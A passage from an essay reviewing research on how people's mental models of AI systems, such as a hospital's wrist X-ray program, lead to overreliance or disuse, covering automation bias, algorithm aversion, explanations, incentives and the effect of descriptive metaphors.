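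Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, also found that people think they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, although both are black boxes to them. They attribute this partly to projection. People have an intuitive sense of how they would make a decision themselves, and they project it onto other people more readily than onto algorithms. A patient may therefore feel that she knows how a radiologist reads a scan, although her own idea of how to read one has little to do with what radiologists do.

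If so, people may demand explanations from algorithms that they would never ask of a human expert. Bonezzi and colleagues worry that holding more accurate algorithms to a stricter standard could harm social welfare. Emma Young, a writer for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, replied that this depends on whether the algorithms really are more accurate, and that clear evidence of accuracy would do more to persuade a sceptical public. Her point applies to the wrist program. A doctor who demanded to know how accurate it is on children would not be applying a double standard, because she could reasonably ask the same of a new colleague.

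Better access to information may not cure the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. The essay predicts that the illusion will grow as answers become easier to get, but this is not an experimental result.

### Folk theories and software as a person

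When people can't see how a system works, they often explain it as they would a person. A doctor who thinks of the wrist program as a junior colleague may expect it to hesitate over a difficult image, learn when she corrects it, and mention a second injury at the edge of the picture. She could reasonably expect this of a colleague, but the program only prints one of two labels and does none of these things.

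Alizadeh and colleagues review earlier research in which people credited robots with more knowledge and ability than the robots had. They also describe a study of conversational devices in which younger children asked personal questions, such as what the device's favourite colour was, while older children asked it to do things they knew humans could do. Both groups were using what they knew about people to find out what the device was.

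People also build folk theories to explain what an algorithm shows them. The best-known evidence comes from a 2015 study by Eslami and colleagues of 40 users of Facebook's News Feed, the list of friends' posts that people see when they open the site. More than half of the participants did not know that an algorithm chose which posts to show. When the researchers showed them the posts it had left out, some realized they had wrongly assumed that their friends were hiding posts from them or had lost interest.

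This was a sensible conclusion from the information they had. If nothing selects the posts, a friend must be responsible when their posts don't appear. Misunderstanding the software had led them to misjudge a friend, and nothing on the screen would have shown them the mistake.

Users who know that an algorithm exists still have to guess what it does. In later work, Eslami and colleagues found that some Facebook users thought the feed depended on how often they interacted with a friend or a type of post. Others thought the algorithm was meant to balance different friends or kinds of content. DeVito and colleagues analysed 102,827 tweets from people reacting to rumours that Twitter would start ranking its timeline. Some of these users had theories about the steps such an algorithm would follow, while others had only a general idea of what an algorithm is.

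Folk theories can also be wrong about where information goes. Yao and colleagues asked people to draw how Bluetooth beacons work. Shops use these small transmitters to offer services based on a customer's location. The most common misconception was that the beacons collect and store information about users. Most participants also thought that the shop or mall that collected the data must own it. People with these beliefs could worry about the beacons and overlook the phone app that may be collecting their data.

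Ideas about AI in general vary even more. Alizadeh and colleagues analysed 50 interviews in which people explained what AI is and what they would expect of a door or a bank account with AI. Some thought of AI as a simple automatic device, and others as an agent in full control or a superpower that teaches itself. If a hospital tells its staff only that a new program "uses AI", people with these different views will expect very different things from it.

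A folk theory can be wrong and still work, like the habits of Norman's calculator users. For example, a user may correctly believe that commenting on her sister's posts will make her see more of them, without knowing anything about the ranking algorithm.

### The shape of the error boundary

Some systems are easier to learn than others, even for the same person. Bansal and colleagues tested whether this depends on the shape of the error boundary. They expected people to learn a boundary more easily if it was simple to describe and if it separated errors from correct answers cleanly.

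The participants were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each played an inspector on an assembly line of objects with different shapes, sizes and colours. A simulated AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. At those rates, a worker should accept only when Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right.

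The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so workers could not learn to spot defects themselves. They could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker in that version first learned to override Marvin on small red circles. She then made mistakes on small blue circles, learned to override Marvin on those too, and made another mistake on a red one. It took her about 45 rounds to realise that colour was irrelevant.

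Her early rule was too narrow, because it covered only some of the objects that Marvin got wrong. A worker who overrode Marvin on every small object would have been following too broad a rule. She would have lost less, since an unnecessary override gives up 4 cents and a missed error costs 16. But she could have learned that Marvin was right about small squares only by paying attention to the feedback after each round.

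Bansal and colleagues then varied the pattern of Marvin's errors. Teams earned more when the errors followed one description, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features, because workers had more possible patterns to consider. But with the number of features held constant, scores rose when the description had more conditions, which the researchers attribute to the errors becoming more specific. So a longer description did not always make a boundary harder to work with, and the number of separate patterns seems to have mattered more.

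They also made the errors less regular. The table shows the chance that Marvin was wrong in each version.

| Object fits the pattern | Object does not fit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Workers improved with time |
| 85% | 0% | Workers improved with time |
| 70% | 0% | Workers improved, but had more trouble learning when to trust Marvin |
| 85% | 15% | Only about half chose the best action, with little improvement |

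The last version was difficult partly because Marvin could fail on any object, so a worker could no longer learn much from one bad result. The payoffs added to the difficulty. Accepting a recommendation outside the pattern earned 4 cents each time when Marvin was never wrong there, but only 1 cent on average when Marvin was wrong 15% of the time (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so a worker who became cautious lost very little. The result therefore reflects both how hard the boundary was to learn and how little workers could gain by learning it.

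The experiment has other limits. Each version began with 25 workers, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying. This may also have removed workers who tried but never found the pattern, which would make learning look easier than it was. The workers received immediate feedback on every decision, whereas a doctor may not learn for weeks that she missed a fracture, or may never find out. Real users would probably learn a messy boundary more slowly than these workers.

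Even so, the experiment supports Bansal and colleagues' argument that a slightly less accurate model may lead to better decisions if people can tell more easily when it fails. The doctor can remember that her program performs poorly on children. If the same number of errors were scattered across patients of all ages, no introduction could give her an equally useful rule.

### Do explanations repair understanding?

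Developers often try to help users by explaining individual outputs, for example by listing the features that counted most towards a prediction or highlighting the part of an image that influenced a label. Whether this helps depends on what the user needs to know.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments with about 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model that used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some could see how much weight the model gave to each feature, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The models made the same predictions in every condition, so any difference in participants' responses came from what they saw.

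People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as a badly wrong price for an unusual apartment. The researchers suggested that the extra information overloaded them.

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing an explanation was available made people feel that they understood an algorithm. This false sense of understanding could lead them to rely on the algorithm's decisions without good reason. A "Why this result?" button may therefore increase reliance even if no one presses it.

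Explanations may also be inaccurate. Many come from a second, simpler model that developers fit to the original model's outputs, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the result. Babic, Gerke and colleagues warned in *Science* against depending on such after-the-fact explanations in health care. Their warning rests on argument rather than an experiment, but users can't easily check for the risk it describes.

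However, in a 2012 study of a music recommender, Kulesza and colleagues found that teaching users how the system worked gave them sounder mental models. These users also took a more active part in getting the recommendations they wanted. But the teaching covered the whole system, so it could help people understand things that an explanation of why it recommended one song would not.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) also found benefits from explaining individual outputs. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested which exit to choose. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so they have little reason to check an explanation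 when doing so takes as long as the task itself.

This account explains much of the disagreement. Seeing a model's weights did not give people a quick way to check its price for an unusual apartment, but people can easily check whether a path drawn through a maze reaches the exit without hitting a wall. A highlighted line on a wrist X-ray is somewhere in between. The doctor can look at that spot and decide whether she sees a crack, which helps her catch false alarms. But if the program misses a fracture, it doesn't highlight the crack, and she has to search the whole image as she would without the program. Highlighted images also can't easily show her how much weaker the program is on children, however many she sees. She would learn that faster from a count of its past errors.

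## How do wrong mental models lead to misuse and disuse?

A wrong mental model can last because it keeps a person from seeing evidence that would correct it. Someone who assumes that an AI system is competent checks its output less, so she misses errors that would have shown her she was wrong. Someone who expects it to be nearly perfect may stop using it after a few errors and never learn that it would have done better than she does. Experiments support parts of both accounts, but they provide more evidence about people's choices than about the beliefs behind them.

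### Misuse: assuming competence and missing errors

Suppose the doctor who reads wrist X-rays believes that her program is good on patients of all ages, so she carefully checks only one in five of its labels for children. On 40 children's images, the program makes 20 errors. She checks eight images, of which about four have wrong labels, and since she is right 75% of the time, she catches three. She wrongly counts the 32 labels she didn't check as correct, so the program seems more than 90% accurate. If she counted only the eight she checked, she would get about 60%, much closer to the true figure of 50%.

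Dratsch, Chen and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this kind of misuse in medicine, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. For each mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they thought came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

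| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three experience groups did about equally well. When they were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got most of the images wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more serious than it was. Reading times fell during the session, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The radiologists may have been checking less or just getting used to the task.

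The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, so it includes both the harm from wrong advice and the help from correct advice. If these radiologists would have been right 60% of the time alone, for example, then correct advice raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. Every radiologist saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how people who trusted the system less would have behaved.

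In a later study, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers went through 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%.

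The readers also looked slightly less closely at those cancers, as the account of misuse predicts. Their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, a drop of about 6%, which seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half their sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall women for tests. On normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% of the women with AI and 21% without it, although the marks should have led them to recall more women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal image on which the AI placed three marks. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the AI, but two did so with it. A general reluctance to recall women would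 raise accuracy on normal images and lower it on cancers. Because every reader used the AI in the second round, the study can't separate this reluctance from a specific trust in areas the AI left unmarked.

False alarms do mislead some readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries. Inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 scans unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly flagged an aneurysm. Very experienced readers judged 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. Long experience may have protected readers here but not in the eye-tracking study because an expert can inspect and dismiss a false alarm, whereas the AI marks nothing for her to inspect when it misses a cancer.

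Looking less at some areas is not always a mistake. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists found breast cancer more accurately with AI while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane makes a similar comparison in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, setting the eye-tracking result beside a study published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to the detection rate of breast specialists. He thinks the difference lies in who reads with the AI. The choice of cases probably matters at least as much. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many AI failures in their test, so the system was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. Paying less attention to unmarked areas is harmful in such a test but would do little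 harm with a system that rarely missed anything.

### Disuse: seeing errors and giving up

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people bet on the forecasts of either a person or a statistical model. In three studies, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. The model was more accurate in every study. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% larger for the airline passengers.

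In four of the five studies, researchers randomly assigned participants to see practice forecasts by the model, the person, both or neither. Participants then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus. In all four, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen the person's forecasts. Across all five studies, 83% of participants who saw both sets saw the model beat the person. Seeing the person's errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person.

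In the larger airline study, which had 1,036 participants, those who had seen no forecasts expected far too much of everyone.

| Exact ranks out of 50 | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, having seen no forecasts | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Expected, having seen both | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual | 6.0 | 2.2 |

Experience therefore made people's beliefs about the model more accurate but their choices worse. Those who had seen both still expected the model to get nearly twice as many ranks right as they would, but they were less willing to bet on it. Onboarding that aims only to lower inflated expectations could correct users' beliefs about a system and still lead them to abandon it for something less accurate.

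Lower confidence in the model explains part of the change. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.75 among people who had seen no forecasts and 3.36 among those who had seen both the model's and their own, while people's confidence in themselves stayed at about 2.9. They seem to have learned more from the model's small errors than from their own large ones. But even among people who were equally confident in the model and the person, most bet on the person, especially if they had seen the model perform.

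Simple disappointment doesn't explain the results very well either. In the smaller airline study, people who had seen the model perform said it did about as well as they had expected. They answered after making their choice, so they may have misremembered what they had expected. The results also count against Einhorn's proposal that people reject algorithms because they think only humans can be perfect. In every condition where the researchers asked, participants thought the model was more likely than the person to make a perfect forecast.

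A belief about learning may have mattered more. Participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If so, a person will stop making errors that the model will keep making. The belief is often reasonable, but it gave participants no reason to choose their own forecasts over the model's here, because they received no feedback to learn from during the ten paid forecasts on students. Dietvorst and colleagues treated these ratings as exploratory and did not test whether they caused the choices.

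People can also reject a good system because they misjudge themselves. In one of the student studies, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts. Some earned money for forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth, and others for forecasts within 20 percentiles, a much easier target. People with the easier target were more confident in their own forecasts but no more confident in the model's, and they were less likely to choose the model. The easier target also made the model's forecasts more likely to qualify for payment, but participants seem to have considered this only for their own forecasts.

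### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Other experiments found the opposite preference. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) showed that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Its six experiments included numeric estimates about a picture and forecasts of how popular songs would be and whom people would find attractive.

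The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments knew where the advice came from but had no record of its errors. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also more confident in the model than in the person until they saw the model perform. So people may generally start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see errors.

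Whether people rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for an algorithm's estimate was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another adviser's. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more likely to bet on a model over another participant than over themselves, although seeing the model err made them less willing to bet on it in both cases.

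Some of the remaining difference may come from what the researchers measured. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved their estimates towards the advice. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to rely entirely on one forecaster, for ten paid forecasts in the student studies and one in the airline studies. A person could move halfway towards every piece of advice and still refuse to hand over the decision. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports another explanation, that people prefer algorithms when deciding for others and humans when deciding for themselves. This seems less convincing, since people in both sets of experiments mostly made forecasts for themselves.

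Neither preference seems to be fixed. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings divided about equally. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not. Professional forecasters in Logg and colleagues' study relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. They may have had a good general sense of their own skill without knowing how it compared with the algorithm's.

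### One AI system with both problems

The same system can lead to misuse by some people and disuse by others. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 non-tutors to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, gave them advice. The researchers selected the cases so that this advice was right 80% of the time overall and always right for the first five cases in each part.

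Averaged across all parts of the experiment, non-tutors were wrong more often than tutors when the AI was wrong (74.4% against 66.0%) and less often when it was right (13.1% against 19.5%). But these averages include a part in which participants saw no advice and still made many of the same errors. Comparing that part with the one in which they saw only the AI's verdict gives a better idea of the advice's effect.

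| Share of wrong answers | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, advice hidden | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI wrong, advice shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| AI right, advice hidden | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI right, advice shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |

Wrong advice raised the tutors' error rate by about 14 percentage points and the non-tutors' by about 22. Correct advice lowered error rates by about 5 points for tutors and 9 for non-tutors. Because the AI was usually right, non-tutors, who followed its advice more closely, were slightly more accurate overall (74.7% against 71.2%).

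Without advice, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% for non-tutors and 80% for the AI, so they had little reason to trust their own judgement over the AI's. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise. If confidence was the reason, the tutors overestimated their own ability, and a lesson about the AI's weaknesses would not have corrected that.

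This explanation is still a guess, because the study did not measure what participants believed. The groups also differed in age, with tutors averaging 22 and non-tutors 39. AI assistance did not improve overall accuracy significantly more for one group than for the other, so the evidence that they relied on the AI differently is stronger than the evidence that one group gained more from it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

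A person can know exactly how accurate she and the AI are and still combine their answers badly. Suppose a doctor and a program each read the same 100 X-rays and get 80 right. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4. They agree on 68 images, and 94% of those answers are correct.

But the doctor and the program look at the same picture, and a faint crack is hard for both to see. Suppose each misreads 20 of 100 images, and 12 of the images are ones they both misread. They are then both right on 72 images and both wrong on 12, so about one in seven of their shared answers is wrong. A doctor who treats the program's agreement as an independent second opinion would expect only about one in 17 to be wrong, and she may feel sure enough to skip a second scan that the patient needs.

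In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions did not consistently do so. Compared with an ideal statistical reasoner, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment and did not account for the overlap between the two.

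These mistakes can partly cancel out. When the radiologist and the AI agree, ignoring the overlap makes her too sure, while giving the AI too little weight makes her less sure. Training that only persuaded her to give the AI more weight could therefore make her overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually better to have either the radiologist or the AI decide a case alone than to have the radiologist decide with the AI's help.

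### How well people and AI do together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed more benefit. Combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better.

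People working with an AI could do better than both people alone and the AI alone only if they usually choose the right answer when they and the AI disagree. The average result across the experiments shows that they often fail to do this, but it doesn't show whether they trust the AI too much or too little. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them tested systems older than current chatbots.

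*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) covers far fewer cases in more detail. It analyses seven medical datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, clinicians with AI advice outperformed both clinicians alone and the AI alone. The last two columns of the table show the two measures of appropriate reliance, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, calculated from the paper's published counts.

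| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
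| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

In the four tasks where clinicians working with the AI did no better than the AI alone, they lost far more by sticking to their own wrong answers than by giving up correct ones. They resisted wrong advice at least 85% of the time, but switched to correct advice no more than 41% of the time. Campagner and colleagues suspect a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it, but these results suggest that the clinicians were too reluctant to accept its correct advice.

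This is nearly the reverse of what Dratsch and colleagues found in mammography. One likely reason is that the clinicians in all seven datasets committed to a diagnosis before they saw any advice, whereas the radiologists in the mammography study read each image with the suggestion in front of them. Using a real AI system instead of a simulated one may also have mattered, since the only two tasks that did so, colorectal lesions and spinal X-rays, were the only two in which clinicians usually switched to correct advice. With seven datasets, this could easily be a coincidence.

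### Poor reliance despite accurate beliefs

People can rely on an AI system badly even when they know exactly how good it is. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model of the decision. A person can accept the AI's answer or solve the problem herself. A correct answer earns a reward, a wrong one costs a penalty, and solving the problem takes effort. If she wants the best result for herself, she will accept the AI's answer whenever

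AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty).

For example, suppose that a correct answer earns 6 points, a wrong one loses 4, and the effort of solving a case is equivalent to losing 1. The last term is then 1 ÷ (6 + 4), or 10 percentage points. A doctor who is right 80% of the time will accept the answers of any system that is right at least 70% of the time. She knows she is more accurate than a system that is right 75% of the time, but she doesn't think the extra accuracy is worth the work. An onboarding course would not change her decision, because she already knows how accurate she and the system are.

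In this model, a bonus for solving a case correctly can restore the balance. The right amount is the cost of effort divided by her chance of being right, or 1.25 points here. Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses with 180 people who identified blurred pictures with AI advice. Everyone had five minutes for 30 pictures and saw how confident the AI was. One group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. Another earned 3 pence for any correct answer, plus 3 more if they had solved the picture themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the picture themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

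| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people were better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Payment greatly reduced how often people clicked to accept the AI's answer, but some participants chose to solve a picture and then entered the answer the AI had just given them, to collect the bonus. People who could earn a bonus on every picture did this 45% of the time, compared with 17% for people without a bonus. Reliance on the AI therefore fell less than the acceptance rate suggests.

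The effects on accuracy are less certain than the paper suggests. Holstein and colleagues report that the overall differences of about one percentage point are highly significant, but with 60 people in each group, differences this small would normally be indistinguishable from chance. The reported significance probably depends on how they weighted the data. The gain of about seven points on pictures where people were better than the AI is more promising, but it needs to be replicated.

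Time pressure should act like effort in the model, since minutes spent on one case are not available for another. The experiment doesn't test this, because everyone had the same time limit. It doesn't cover liability either, but the same arithmetic shows how much liability could matter. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example loses another 10 points if she overrides the program and is wrong, because the hospital will ask why she ignored it. She should then accept a system that is right only 50% of the time. If she instead loses those 10 points for following a wrong label, she should reject any system that is right less than 85% of the time, even though she is right only 80% of the time herself. Doctors with the same accurate beliefs can therefore misuse a system in one hospital and disuse it in another, depending on which mistake is penalized.

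A wish for control may also lead people to reject good systems. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Letting people adjust forecasts doesn't correct their beliefs about the algorithm's accuracy, so those beliefs probably don't explain all disuse.

### How to isolate the role of the mental model

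None of these experiments fully isolates the effect of beliefs. Dietvorst and colleagues came closest, because they randomly varied what people saw and then measured their confidence. But they did not randomly vary confidence itself, so irritation at the model's errors, for instance, could have lowered both confidence in the model and willingness to use it. Holstein and colleagues varied payment and kept the AI the same, but they did not check whether beliefs changed. People could also have taken the bonus for low-confidence pictures as a warning that the AI was likely to be wrong.

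A mammography pilot, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tried to influence radiologists' attitudes to AI before they read the images, then measured how far their decisions differed from the correct category and from the AI's suggestion. This is progress, but radiologists can view AI more favourably without knowing where a particular system fails.

A better test would change one specific belief and keep everything else the same. A hospital could tell a randomly chosen half of its doctors that the wrist program is right on 77% of images, and tell the other half that it is right on 95% of adults' images and 50% of children's. Both statements are true of the same program and the same 100 images. Before the doctors made any decisions, the hospital would give them a short quiz to check whether they expected different error rates for adults and children.

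If the mental model matters, doctors who know about the difference should accept fewer labels for children and about as many as before for adults. If they accept fewer labels for everyone, the introduction has probably made them warier in general. Within each half, the hospital could also vary the time allowed per image or who takes the blame for an error. If doctors who pass the test still accept wrong labels for children when they are short of time, the hospital should change their workload before adding more training.

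## How do names, descriptions and metaphors shape expectations before first use?

Doctors will usually have some beliefs about the wrist program before the hospital tries to influence them. By the time a doctor attends the half-hour introduction, she may have seen the vendor call the program "expert-level" and heard a colleague say that it misses everything. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) repeats a list of such influences from earlier research: advertisements, brands, word of mouth, product reviews, discussion forums and experience with related products.

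Two psychological theories make opposite predictions about the effect of these expectations. According to assimilation theory, people perceive what they expect, so a flattering description should improve their opinion of a system. According to contrast theory, people judge a system by how it compares with what they expected, so the same description should lead to disappointment. Suppose a colleague tells the doctor that the program reads like a senior radiologist, and it then misses an obvious break. She might excuse the error (assimilation) or hold it against the program more than she otherwise would (contrast). Both theories predict her opinion of the program, but not whether she will accept its correct labels and override its wrong ones.

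### Competence and warmth

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the two theories with a chatbot that helped people plan a holiday. The replies were actually typed by five customer-support workers, who used a database of flights and hotels and did not know how the researchers had described the bot to each participant. Participants in four groups read one line saying that the bot was modelled on a trained professional travel assistant, a shrewd travel executive, a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, depending on the group. A fifth group read no such line.

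The researchers chose these metaphors because other people had rated them high or low on competence and on warmth. According to an influential theory, people judge one another mainly by these two qualities. The first study had 140 participants. In a separate study, 80 people each read one of the four descriptions and rated their interest in trying the bot, but never used it. All ratings below use five-point scales.

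| | Low-competence metaphor | High-competence metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in trying the bot, from the description alone | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Usability expected before the conversation | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the conversation | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it, after the conversation | 4.25 | 3.42 |

The metaphors that attracted people therefore also left them less satisfied. People who read no metaphor expected almost as much (2.99) as those who read a high-competence one, so a company does not get modest expectations just by avoiding boasts.

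Contrast theory fits the results for competence, but warmth worked differently. People were more willing to cooperate with a bot that had a warm metaphor (4.23 against 3.85) and wrote more to it (about 101 words per conversation against 82). But warmth had no clear effect on whether they wanted to keep using the bot.

In a further study, Khadpe and colleagues gave 120 people either no metaphor or one of five that ranged from a toddler to a trained professional. Only the toddler reliably stood out on willingness to keep using the bot, although they describe a steady fall in willingness as the metaphor became more competent. The toddler scored 4.42, while the young student, recent graduate and trained professional scored between 3.35 and 3.55, with no statistically significant differences among them. People may have liked the toddler because the idea of one booking flights is slightly comic.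 The toddler was also one of the two low-competence metaphors in the first study, so it may account for much of that result too.

Khadpe and colleagues suggest, but did not test, attracting people with a metaphor that implies competence and then lowering their expectations as soon as they start, for instance by having the bot mention that it is still learning. They paid participants to use whichever bot they were given. Ordinary customers put off by a bot described as a toddler would never try it, and the people who did try it might be unusually patient or fond of novelties.

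The low-competence metaphors were also false, since a trained human wrote every reply. People liked the bot best when they started with the less accurate idea of it. A designer who chose a metaphor by satisfaction scores could therefore leave users with a poor mental model. For example, someone who thinks of a medical program as a toddler may ignore it when it is right. The experiment can't show whether this would happen, because it measured opinions and intentions, not whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice.

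Companies have tended to describe their chatbots as competent. Fifty people rated the published descriptions of five social chatbots (Xiaoice, Mitsuku, Tay, Replika and Woebot), and on average placed their competence between that of a recent graduate and a trained professional. Khadpe and colleagues also point to the different fates of Tay and Xiaoice, two Microsoft chatbots that shared underlying technology. Microsoft described Tay as an AI with "no chill" and Xiaoice as an "empathetic ear". Users provoked Tay into offensive behaviour and Microsoft withdrew it, while Xiaoice gained millions of users. But the two chatbots served different countries, and Khadpe and colleagues accept that the metaphors can't be the whole explanation.

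### Motives and minds

A description can also attribute motives to a system. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to a chatbot that offered mental health support. Beforehand, they told participants that the chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Some participants used a chatbot built on GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, and others used a much simpler rule-based one. The description did not change how either chatbot worked.

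Participants who thought the chatbot was caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, and the effect was stronger with GPT-3. About 88% of those told that it was caring agreed afterwards, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative did. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, but participants decided whether to believe them, and those who dismissed a warning may have been more trusting to begin with. This weakens the comparison between people who saw the chatbot as caring and people who did not. The outcomes were again mostly ratings, so the study is better evidence about attitudes than about reliance.

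For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, in November 2024. One video presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions. All three videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short account of how LLMs learn from data.

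Participants then rated how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from one to seven.

| Type of capacity | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that includes intentions and self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

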